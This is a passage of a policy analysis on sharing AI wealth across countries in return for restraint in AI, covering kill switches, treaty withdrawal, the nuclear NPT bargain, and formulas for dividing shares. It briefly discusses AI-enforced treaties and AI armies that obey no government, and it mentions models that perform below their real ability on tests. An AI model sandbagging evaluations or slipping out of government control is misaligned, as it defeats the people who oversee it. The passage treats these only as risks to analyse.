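*Shared kill switches* would let one country turn off another's AI. Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that, under Plan A, American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. If China detected a breach, it would destroy the American data centres. Chips and software, the "dry tinder" of the title, would accumulate during the agreement while governments suppressed better ways of using them. Davidson argues that a country that broke the deal could therefore gain a large advantage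 almost at once by using the banned techniques. China would have to notice the breach and act before the United States gained that advantage.

A kill switch would also fail if a much more efficient algorithm made large data centres unnecessary. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* asked how any deal between the two governments could survive once each could secretly run superintelligent systems.

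Even a reliable switch would be a poor way to enforce payment. A country owed 5% of the leader's AI income would get nothing if it used the switch to destroy the machines that earn that income. The threat might deter forbidden training, but few would believe that a country would carry it out over a late dividend. A threat to stop a few chips for a few days would be more credible. However, Plan A gives the switches to the United States and China, so a country such as Kenya could not use them to enforce its share.

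*Splitting the model weights*, as MacAskill proposes for the founders of an international project, prevents any member from running the model without the others. This protects members only while a replacement is hard to train. If computing needs fall threefold each year, the rate mentioned earlier, and prices stay constant, the leader could replace a $1 trillion model four years later for about $12 billion. The leader could also secretly copy the full weights when the members combine them to run the model.

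*Step-by-step growth* is meant to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow in proportion to each other, each ready to retaliate if the other grew too fast. A small breach would bring a small punishment, and both would have future cooperation to lose. Moorhouse says this would require that each side can see the other's strength, that no single breach can be decisive, and that both care enough about the future.

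A simple repeated game shows why the second requirement matters most. Say each country earns 5 a year while both cooperate. A country that cheats earns 8 in the first year, but its rival retaliates, so it earns 2 in every later year. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit received next year. Cooperation pays if

5 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 8 + 2*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which is true when *δ* is at least 0.5. A moderately patient government would therefore cooperate. But if cheating brought a decisive advantage worth 10 every year, it would pay at any value of *δ*, and no amount of patience would keep the government honest.

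Equal growth would be hard to maintain. Scott Alexander calculates in Astral Codex Ten that if the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. In Plan A, countries confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor. They may also have to limit their defences, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which left each vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Moorhouse mainly worries that a country could secretly build up the technology it needed to break away.

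*AI-assisted enforcement* is the only one of these devices that might bind a country that had already won. Moorhouse considers several forms. A country could give an AI system authority to punish breaches by its rival, or the power to damage its own side if its own government broke the deal. The two powers could also build a joint military force, controlled by AI systems that would enforce the treaty and obey neither government. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder version, in which states use AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty. If such agents ran the leading country's tax office and armed forces, its president might be unable to stop the payments.

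But China would have to be sure that the American systems worked this way, and developers cannot yet reliably determine a model's goals. The leader could also train new agents without the restriction, unless the existing ones could stop it. A joint army strong enough to restrain a superpower would be a disaster if its AI had the wrong goals or if someone gained control of it. Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work, but more hopeful than not, partly because countries could combine them.

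The two powers could also merge important functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in most cases, their currencies. If they developed frontier AI jointly and depended on each other to run it, there might never be a separate winner who had to be persuaded to pay. Such a merger would require far more trust at the start than a promise of dividends.

A promise of future payment is easier to believe when the promised share is small. On the logarithmic scale from the previous section, a winner with 10,000 units loses about 0.004 of its 4 units of value by paying 1%, and 0.30, about 70 times as much, by paying half. Ordinary motives such as respect for law, the wish for a good name or generosity might be enough to make a winner pay 1%, but it would be reckless to rely on them for half.

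### Leaving the agreement

A leader may not need to break the agreement, because most treaties allow their members to leave. Finke surveyed agreements on arms and the environment and found many such exits:

- The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states.
- North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it, and announced it again in 2003. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal.
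- Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, before the treaty expired.
- The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined, and gave notice again four years later.

*Avoiding new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) describes New START, which expired in 2026, as the latest of several arms control agreements that governments have let lapse without a replacement, in addition to the many they have violated or left over the last 20 years. Messmer still considers arms control crucial because Cold War agreements helped create stability and restrain arms races. An arms control treaty can be useful even if it eventually ends, but a claim to future income loses most of its value if it ends before the income arrives.

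Finke recommends a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension, for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. During the first five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely continue. A member could withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

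Four months is a reasonable notice period for that purpose, but it offers little protection to a state that is owed money. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by around seven months, so a trailing state that began racing on the day it received notice would probably still be behind when the agreement ended.

A five-year term would be even worse for a shareholder if AI wealth grew quickly. If the pool doubled every year for ten years, the first five annual payments would make up only 3% of the ten-year total (31 units out of 1,023).

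The sponsors could leave out the withdrawal clause, and Finke would do so if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A member can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, but the arrival of very powerful AI would be a weak excuse because the treaty would have been written with it in mind. Still, Finke expects some governments to insist on a way out before they join, and a leader that faced no punishment could ignore the rule anyway.

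Sponsors could separate the share from the rest of the agreement by transferring it in stages. Suppose they gave a national fund 1% of an AI company's stock each year for ten years. If the United States withdrew after six years, the fund would keep 6%, at least as long as American courts protected it. But the recipient would also have less to lose by leaving as time passed. After nine years it would risk only the last 1%, unless the sponsors could take back stock it already held.

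### What a fragile agreement is worth

Even people who recommend an agreement may expect it to fail. Plan A, in a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, argues that treaties can't last forever and cites the roughly thirty years of the START treaties as an example. Its scenario therefore uses the agreement, while it lasts, to make AI safe.

Friedman cites the scenario's own analysis, which gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is about 6.3% a year, since 0.937<sup>10</sup> is about 0.52. If payments stopped completely once either happened, a state promised ten equal annual payments could expect to receive about 71% of the money. If the payments doubled every year, it could expect only about 56%, because most of the money would be due near the end, when the agreement was least likely to have survived.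 These figures are too low if an impaired agreement still paid something, and too high if a leader might refuse to pay while the agreement was still in force.

The government in the earlier example would sign in return for 0.5% of a $2 trillion pool only if it thought the chance of payment was at least 40%. If it thought the agreement had a 52% chance of surviving until the payment was due, and a 75% chance of paying if it survived, the combined chance would be 39%, and the government would refuse.

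## What the nuclear bargain promised, what it delivered, and how far it carries over

The nuclear bargain, which has lasted for more than fifty years, promised states peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. The nuclear powers never offered anyone a fixed share of the wealth from nuclear energy, and it is doubtful how much restraint their offer produced. People who want to share AI's benefits often cite the bargain, reasoning that if its promise helped to persuade states to give up the bomb, a share of AI wealth might persuade them to accept restraint in AI.

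### From a uranium bank to a treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments with nuclear material hand some of it to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in regions short of power. The material it held would not be available for bombs. The plan also served American Cold War interests. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University who co-wrote a series of posts on Atoms for Peace as a model for AI, describes it as a way to reinforce American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence.

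The uranium bank played only a small role, because the United States preferred to deal with each recipient directly. Congress loosened the secrecy rules in 1954, and the government then signed agreements with dozens of countries and supplied many of them with research reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and its Statute gave it the smaller task of promoting peaceful nuclear technology and checking that nobody used its help for military purposes. The Statute also forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions beyond those the Statute provides for. A country that received a reactor had to use it peacefully but did not have to give up nuclear weapons altogether.

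The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) added that requirement. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. Its main exchange is in five articles:

- Article II: states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.
- Article III: these states accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material.
- Article IV: every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help others develop it must cooperate in doing so, with due regard for poorer regions.
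- Article V: the nuclear powers will make the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available to everyone else.
- Article VI: all members will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

The IAEA Bulletin (2005) described the treaty as a system of "rewards and benefits" for states that forgo nuclear weapons. Of the four parts of an assured share, the reward has a clear holder and a clear condition, but no base and hardly any guarantee. Article IV calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, a phrase so vague that a supplier could claim to have complied by training ten Kenyan technicians or by building Kenya a power station. For most kinds of technology, a member gets permission to buy but has to find the money itself.

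### Explosions at cost price

Article V contains the closest thing to a share. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosions. A device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so a state that gave up bombs had to give up these explosives too. Under Article V, the nuclear powers would provide the explosions as a service, charging as little as possible for the devices and nothing for the research behind them. The AI equivalent would be a right to use frontier models for the cost of running them, without contributing to the cost of training.

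No country received such an explosion under the treaty. The United States carried out 27 tests for its own programme, Project Plowshare, and cancelled it in 1977. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 peaceful explosions before stopping in 1988. The explosions left radioactive contamination, and ordinary methods were often cheaper. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. It has not entered into force, but in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of it, so the promise no longer had any practical effect.

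The nuclear powers did not exactly break this promise, but it covered the benefits of only one technology, which turned out to have few. Nuclear power stations, meanwhile, became a large industry, so a claim on the industry's total revenue would have kept its value. A state offered cheap access to one kind of AI system runs the same risk that the technology will prove to have little value, and would be safer with a share of all AI revenue.

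### What the IAEA has to spend

Poorer countries receive most of their free nuclear help through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training and equipment for purposes such as treating cancer, controlling insect pests and managing water. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) forecasts €129.1 million for the programme in 2026. Of this, about €92.1 million is for core projects, extra contributions should provide €35 million, and recipients pay €2 million. Nuclear inspections get €171.4 million from the regular budget, which members are legally obliged to fund.

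Members agree on a voluntary funding target for the core projects and a suggested contribution from each country. IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set the target at €98 million, and it stays there in 2026 and 2027. With inflation of 2% a year, the fund would lose about 4% of its purchasing power over those two years.

Together, governments have paid most of what the agency suggested. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), payments reached 92% to 99% of the target every year from 2015 to 2024. In 2024, 111 states paid in full, 16 paid in part and 50 paid nothing. The United States provided €23.7 million, about a quarter of the total, and could legally stop paying.

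Including extra contributions, the programme had €135.4 million in 2024, up from €78.9 million in 2015. The IAEA helped 151 countries and territories in 2024, an average of about €900,000 each. The world's reactors generated roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity that year. At an assumed price of €50 per megawatt-hour, this was worth €135 billion, a thousand times the programme's funding. If the treaty had promised poorer countries 1% of those sales, they would have received ten times what they got.

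Compulsory payments have not been more reliable than voluntary ones. The EU complained that members still owed €124.2 million in regular dues, equal to nearly a third of the regular budget assessment for 2025. Payments to the voluntary fund for the same year reached 99.6% of the target, probably because governments had agreed on a target low enough to pay easily. That high rate is therefore weak evidence that they would keep paying a share large enough to matter to their own taxpayers.

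The programme also rewards restraint poorly, because a country qualifies by joining the IAEA, whether or not it has joined the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an American government audit, lists the technical aid the programme gave to countries outside the treaty between 1997 and 2007. Like money from the Windfall Clause, this aid gives a government no reason to sign.

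### Complaints about access

Developing countries have objected to these arrangements for decades. In June 2026, G-77 and China (2026), speaking for developing countries at the IAEA's board, complained that the programme's funding was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". The group was glad that payments to the voluntary fund had reached 99.6% of the target, but noted that the programme's total new resources had fallen in 2025. It considered extra contributions unreliable because donors choose when to make them. It also protested that some countries delayed or refused equipment deliveries and denied visas to people due to attend training.

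The group's other main demand was technical cooperation without conditions, which would rule out most of what a sponsor might want in return. The two sides clashed over this in 2006, when the IAEA's board declined to help Iran with a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* reports that countries including Cuba, Indonesia and Syria complained that the programme had become a political tool, while Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation. Article IV does not clearly settle the dispute, since Iran had a right to peaceful technology and the reactor could serve either purpose. An AI agreement that rewarded "responsible development" would invite more disputes of this kind than one that paid countries to keep their training runs below a stated limit.

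By September 2026, IAEA members could not agree on the resolutions that usually set out what the agency should do. The General Conference adopted none of the five, including the one on technical cooperation, according to a statement by Russia's mission in Vienna reported in РИА Новости's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The technical cooperation programme continues, but recipients have lost one of their main opportunities to influence its priorities.

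### Complaints about disarmament

Many non-nuclear states care more about Article VI than about technical help. The article requires only negotiations on disarmament and sets no deadline or numerical target. The global nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from decisions they made for their own reasons as the Cold War ended. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty to disarm at the International Court of Justice. In 2016 the court dismissed its cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan without deciding whether they had met such a duty.

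The non-nuclear states once had some bargaining power because the treaty was initially due to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, in return for a set of disarmament principles and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Each state can still withdraw, but together they can no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. The holders of an AI share would make a similar mistake if they accepted permanent limits on training in return for payments that still depended on later negotiations.

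Members review the treaty every five years or so, and the May 2026 review was the third in a row to end without agreement. The immediate cause was a dispute over a sentence about Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping language that criticised Iran, while Iran objected to that language and to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

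The nuclear powers had already weakened the draft. Flatoff and Kimball report that all five worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons, though they disagreed about much else. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became vaguer, including the principle that extending the treaty forever does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons forever. The last version called for "constructive dialogue", which could help future arms control discussions.

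*Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) concludes that members still support the treaty strongly in words but have done little to follow through. The treaty nevertheless remains in force, and nearly all of its non-nuclear members still keep their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Either they have found the treaty worthwhile without much disarmament by the nuclear powers, or they wanted nuclear weapons less than the idea of a bargain suggests.

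### What the statistics can show

Several researchers have asked whether peaceful nuclear help made countries more or less likely to seek the bomb. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a military threat. The association held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

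Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) looks at a much narrower category, which Kroenig calls sensitive assistance. It covers help designing a weapon, supplies of weapons material, and help building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Kroenig identified only about fourteen such transfers in the second half of the twentieth century. The recipients were more likely than similar states to acquire nuclear weapons. Recipients included China, Israel and Pakistan, which built bombs, and Japan and Brazil, which did not.

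Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own aid programme, using records of its projects since 1972. They expected some of this aid to make a weapons programme cheaper. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. If the link is causal, the treaty's reward sometimes weakened the restraint it was meant to encourage.

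But these associations may not be causal, because suppliers choose which countries to help (a selection problem). In a second study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies themselves, other democracies. A country with powerful enemies has its own reasons to want a bomb, so nuclear help and weapons programmes could occur together even if neither caused the other.

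An invented example shows how misleading the raw figures could be. Suppose that a quarter of threatened countries seek the bomb and no safe country does, whether or not they receive help:

| | Countries | Seek the bomb | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened, helped | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Threatened, not helped | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Safe, helped | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Safe, not helped | 64 | 0 | 0% |
| All helped | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
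| All not helped | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |

The help had no effect at all, yet countries that received it seem more than eight times as likely to seek the bomb. Comparing threatened countries only with other threatened countries removes this apparent effect. Researchers can correct for threats because wars and disputes leave public records, but they cannot correct for a government's secret desire for a bomb, which gives it an extra reason to ask for a reactor.

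Others doubt that civilian programmes are so dangerous. Hymans (2011), in a study of Yugoslavia under Tito, argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper the weapons efforts of developing countries. A physicist with a foreign fellowship, for instance, might never come home. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller argues that a civilian programme creates political obstacles to building weapons. It attracts attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to discover, and its need for foreign fuel and parts makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions. Miller credits much of this to governments that feared proliferation and acted to prevent it.

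Selection biases estimates of the treaty's own effect in the opposite direction. Governments with no interest in nuclear weapons lose little by signing, so members would look restrained even if the treaty did nothing. To account for this, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) used each state's record with other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

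This is probably the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains states, but it is not conclusive. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that earlier studies reached different results, and examines whether anyone can identify the treaty's effect at all. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and very few have stayed out of the treaty, so there are few cases to compare. Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, their result covers the treaty as a whole. Inspections and the knowledge that rivals had signed may explain the entire effect, with the promised technology contributing nothing.

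### What happened in four countries

India's case shows what can go wrong when the benefit is a machine. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier required international inspections. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a category that Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had recognised six years earlier, although India had refused to sign the treaty. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but the reactor kept running until 2010. If Canada had offered annual payments instead, it could have stopped paying in 1974, and India would not have had the plutonium from CIRUS.

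Ukraine received payment for giving up weapons it already had. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, although Russia controlled the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia for dismantling. In return it would receive compensation for the uranium inside them, mostly as fuel for its power stations, along with American money and relief from debts to Russia. The exchange would happen in steps, and over the first ten months Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of uranium. The last warheads left in 1996.

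Ukraine also received a promise with no end date. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom undertook to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had obtained the fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, but by 2014 it had none left to bargain with. The commitment problem would predict this difference between the two promises. Nobody knows whether keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine, since it would have had to take control of them and maintain them, probably under sanctions.

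In the deal with North Korea, the United States was slow to deliver and North Korea cheated. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon and let inspectors monitor the site. The United States promised to provide 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and to organise the construction of two power reactors by about 2003. Congress disliked the deal and was reluctant to fund it, so the oil often arrived late. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002.

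That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make material for a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The freeze had nevertheless kept Yongbyon from producing plutonium for eight years. A limited payment had secured a long delay, and most of the deal's cost was due only at the end. Some critics still see the deal as a failure. Its weakness was that inspectors could verify the freeze at Yongbyon but could not see what went on elsewhere.

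Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, thirteen years after signing it, having waited partly in the hope that Israel would join. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Egypt within months of ratification. For forty years, however, Egypt's main reward for ratifying was permission to buy power reactors it could not afford. It planned to have eight by the end of the century, but could not obtain enough finance and shelved the plan after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Construction of its first nuclear power station, at El Dabaa, began only in 2022, with a Russian loan of $25 billion to cover 85% of the cost.

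Egypt still kept its promise. It had made peace with Israel in 1979 and was receiving large amounts of American aid, which probably mattered more than the hope of reactors. Its main complaint is about the Middle East zone that members endorsed in 1995 but have never created. The 2015 review conference broke down over a proposed meeting on the zone, which the United States opposed. In 2026 Egypt joined five other countries in criticising the nuclear powers for being inflexible.

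### Alliances and pressure

Many of the countries best able to build nuclear weapons refrained for reasons that had little to do with technology sharing. West Germany and Japan relied on American nuclear weapons for their defence. South Africa built six bombs in secret, then dismantled them around 1990 as the threats it faced receded and white rule was ending. It joined the NPT in 1991, after deciding to disarm.

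South Korea is a mixed case. In the early 1970s it was secretly working towards a bomb and tried to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger their alliance and the loans South Korea needed for its power reactors. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, pressed it to ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975. The French deal collapsed the next year. Nuclear technology helped change the government's mind, but mainly through the threat of losing access to it, and the government also faced a threat about the American troops who defended the country.

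Governments have also asked for more restraint than the NPT requires. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) discusses proposals to stop the spread of plants that make nuclear fuel, including guaranteed fuel supplies and a stricter "Gold Standard" for American cooperation agreements. The United Arab Emirates accepted that standard in 2009. It agreed not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, then bought four power reactors from South Korea. Access was an effective inducement because the country was rich, wanted electricity and had no enrichment plant to close. Qatar's recent deal for American AI chips is similar, since Qatar also accepted controls in return for permission to make a large purchase.

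These cases suggest that the sponsors of an AI agreement should not rely on a share alone. Even a generous share would probably influence Taiwan or South Korea less than a threat to the American military protection they depend on. A share might matter more to countries such as Indonesia or Brazil, which have no comparable protection to lose.

### Is there a weapons-grade AI?

The nuclear bargain depends on being able to separate peaceful technology from weapons. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the type that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use fuel with 3% to 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%. Inspectors can measure the percentage and weigh the material, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb.

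Hatz argues that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material and that nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. The usual substitute is a limit on the computing power used in training, but computing power measures what went into a model, not what it can do. Hatz prefers "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue until tests reveal an ability they have agreed in advance to treat as dangerous. The tests would have to be good enough to detect when a model performs below its real ability.

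The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is also blurred. Enriching uranium for a power station takes about two-thirds or more of the work needed to make it suitable for a bomb, so a country with a large fuel plant could be close to a weapon without breaking any rule. This is why Iran's enrichment caused a crisis even though Iran called it peaceful. The NPT has survived for decades despite this, though it has needed constant argument and, in Iran's case, has not prevented war.

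A more serious difference is that useful access to AI is itself a capability, and more useful models transfer more power. A hospital's radiotherapy machine doesn't bring a country closer to a bomb, but a model that helps Egyptian engineers find faults in their own software could also help them break into someone else's. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, named after Eisenhower's plan, would therefore have to restrict some of the benefits it offers. In the nuclear studies, too, the most sensitive help has the clearest link to weapons. Giving countries money instead of access largely avoids this problem.

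Eisenhower also had more to give away than any president has now. In 1953 the American government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, and private companies could not own any until 1964. Today companies own the leading AI models. A president could restrict chip exports or ask Congress to tax AI profits, but could not simply hand over a share of the companies' revenue. However, AI already earns revenue that could be shared. Nuclear power earned nothing in 1953 and little in 1968, so a share of that revenue would have been worth almost nothing when governments were negotiating the treaty.

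### The case against the nuclear model, and some replies

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison for three reasons:

- AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and matters most in geopolitics as a weapon.
- AI needs no scarce ingredient like plutonium. A few companies dominate the making of advanced chips, but smugglers already evade the controls, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.
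- A country with even one old nuclear weapon is in a different position from a country with none, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

The article describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. It recommends learning instead from bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

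AI's wide usefulness makes it harder to control, but it also makes a share more attractive. Egypt managed without nuclear power for forty years, but few governments would expect to manage without AI for that long. A share of the income from a technology used in every industry could be worth far more than anything the IAEA has distributed.

The argument about scarcity is strong over decades and weaker over the next few years. Belfield compared the two supply chains and found fewer manufacturers at many steps in chip-making than for any of the controlled nuclear goods. Nuclear controls also failed to stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework* accepts that export controls can buy time, which is the main purpose of several proposed AI agreements. A permanent ban like Article II would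 need a better basis.

AI's value comes in degrees, which counts against a treaty that divides countries into those with AI and those without. This matters less for an agreement that aims only to prevent superintelligence, since the same article concedes that such a breakthrough could give its creator a lasting advantage. Unlike the bomb, which a country either has or does not have, AI can be limited to different degrees, so an agreement could pay more to countries that accept lower limits.

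Verification may be the hardest part of the nuclear bargain to apply to AI. IAEA inspectors seal containers, install cameras and take samples from surfaces, where traces of enriched uranium can remain for years. A stolen or secretly trained model can be copied without leaving a comparable physical trace. Inspectors can count chips, but they would also need to know how the chips were being used, because the same chips can serve a hospital or train a forbidden model.

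Some people think this is manageable without new technology. Another article in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. The auditors could examine staff, plans and spending as well as chips. This would be far more intrusive than counting uranium, and it would work best where development is concentrated in a few known companies. The same auditors could check the revenue from which a share is calculated. The IAEA offers no precedent for that task, because no country has ever had a claim on nuclear revenue.

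## Dividing shares by country, by population or by economic size

Auditors could establish how much AI revenue there is to share, but the parties would still need a division formula to set each state's share. India would get 34 times as much from a pool divided by population as from one divided equally among countries. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state with about 9,500 people, would get about 4,500 times as much from an equal division as from one by population.

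### Five formulas

Let *N* be the number of states. State *i* has a population of *P<sub>i</sub>*, a gross domestic product (GDP) of *Y<sub>i</sub>* and an average income of *y<sub>i</sub>* = *Y<sub>i</sub>* / *P<sub>i</sub>*. *P* and *Y* are the world totals. The state's share, *s<sub>i</sub>*, could be:

- Equal by country: *s<sub>i</sub>* = 1 / *N*
- By population: *s<sub>i</sub>* = *P<sub>i</sub>* / *P*
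- By economic size: *s<sub>i</sub>* = *Y<sub>i</sub>* / *Y*
- Weighted towards low incomes: *s<sub>i</sub>* = *P<sub>i</sub>* *g*(*y<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P<sub>j</sub>* *g*(*y<sub>j</sub>*), where *g* falls as income rises, so that a person in a poor country counts for more than a person in a rich one
- Mixed: *s<sub>i</sub>* = *a* / *N* + *b* *P<sub>i</sub>* / *P* + *c* *Y<sub>i</sub>* / *Y*, where *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1

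Economists can compare GDPs at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in local prices. A haircut costs far less in Lagos than in New York, so it adds less to GDP at market rates, but PPP counts the two equally. PPP therefore makes poor countries' economies look larger than market rates do.

People often call the population formula "per capita", but the phrase covers two arrangements. In one, each person has an equal claim and receives the money. In the other, the state holds a single claim, sized by its population. From a pool of $100 billion, India would get $17.7 billion either way. Under the first arrangement, each Indian would receive $12.15. Under the second, the government would receive everything and could spend it on power stations in one region. Where the state holds the claim, a dictator controls the portions calculated for all the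 citizens, which is a serious objection if the portions are large.

### A pool of $100 billion

The calculations below divide $100 billion, the value of MacAskill's 10% reserve for countries in good standing if the project were worth $1 trillion. They use approximate figures for 2025, based on United Nations population estimates and International Monetary Fund GDP estimates.

| | Population (millions) | GDP at market rates ($ billion) | GDP at PPP ($ billion) |
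|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,460 | 4,100 | 17,700 |
| China | 1,420 | 19,400 | 41,000 |
| United States | 347 | 30,600 | 30,600 |
| Germany | 84 | 5,000 | 6,100 |
| Nigeria | 238 | 290 | 2,200 |
| Tuvalu | 0.0095 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| World | 8,230 | 117,000 | 208,000 |

The low-income formula here sets *g*, each person's weight, to 1 − *y<sub>i</sub>* / 88,200, where $88,200 is American GDP per person at PPP. Countries with GDP per person at or above that level get nothing. The equal division covers the 193 members of the United Nations. Each cell gives the state's total, followed by the amount per person.

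| | Equal by country | By population | By GDP, market rates | By GDP, PPP | Weighted to low incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $518m / $0.35 | $17.7bn / $12.15 | $3.5bn / $2.40 | $8.5bn / $5.83 | $21.4bn / $14.66 |
| China | $518m / $0.36 | $17.3bn / $12.15 | $16.6bn / $11.68 | $19.7bn / $13.88 | $16.2bn / $11.43 |
| United States | $518m / $1.49 | $4.2bn / $12.15 | $26.2bn / $75.37 | $14.7bn / $42.40 | 0 |
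| Germany | $518m / $6.17 | $1.0bn / $12.15 | $4.3bn / $50.88 | $2.9bn / $34.91 | $0.25bn / $3.00 |
| Nigeria | $518m / $2.18 | $2.9bn / $12.15 | $0.25bn / $1.04 | $1.1bn / $4.44 | $3.6bn / $15.21 |
| Tuvalu | $518m / $54,540 | $115,000 / $12.15 | $60,000 / $6.30 | $34,000 / $3.54 | $148,000 / $15.57 |

China does about equally well under four of the five formulas because its average income is close to the world average. It therefore has little reason to fight over whether shares should follow population or GDP, but it would care how GDP was measured. The American share is more than 50% larger than China's at market exchange rates, while China's is about a third larger than America's at PPP. The United States would lose $11.4 billion by accepting PPP instead of market rates.

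A steeper *g* would favour the poorest countries much more. With the gentle weighting in the table, a Nigerian gets a third more than a Chinese person. If the weight were 1 / *y<sub>i</sub>*, the Nigerian would get about three times as much.

### What MacAskill's reserve would pay

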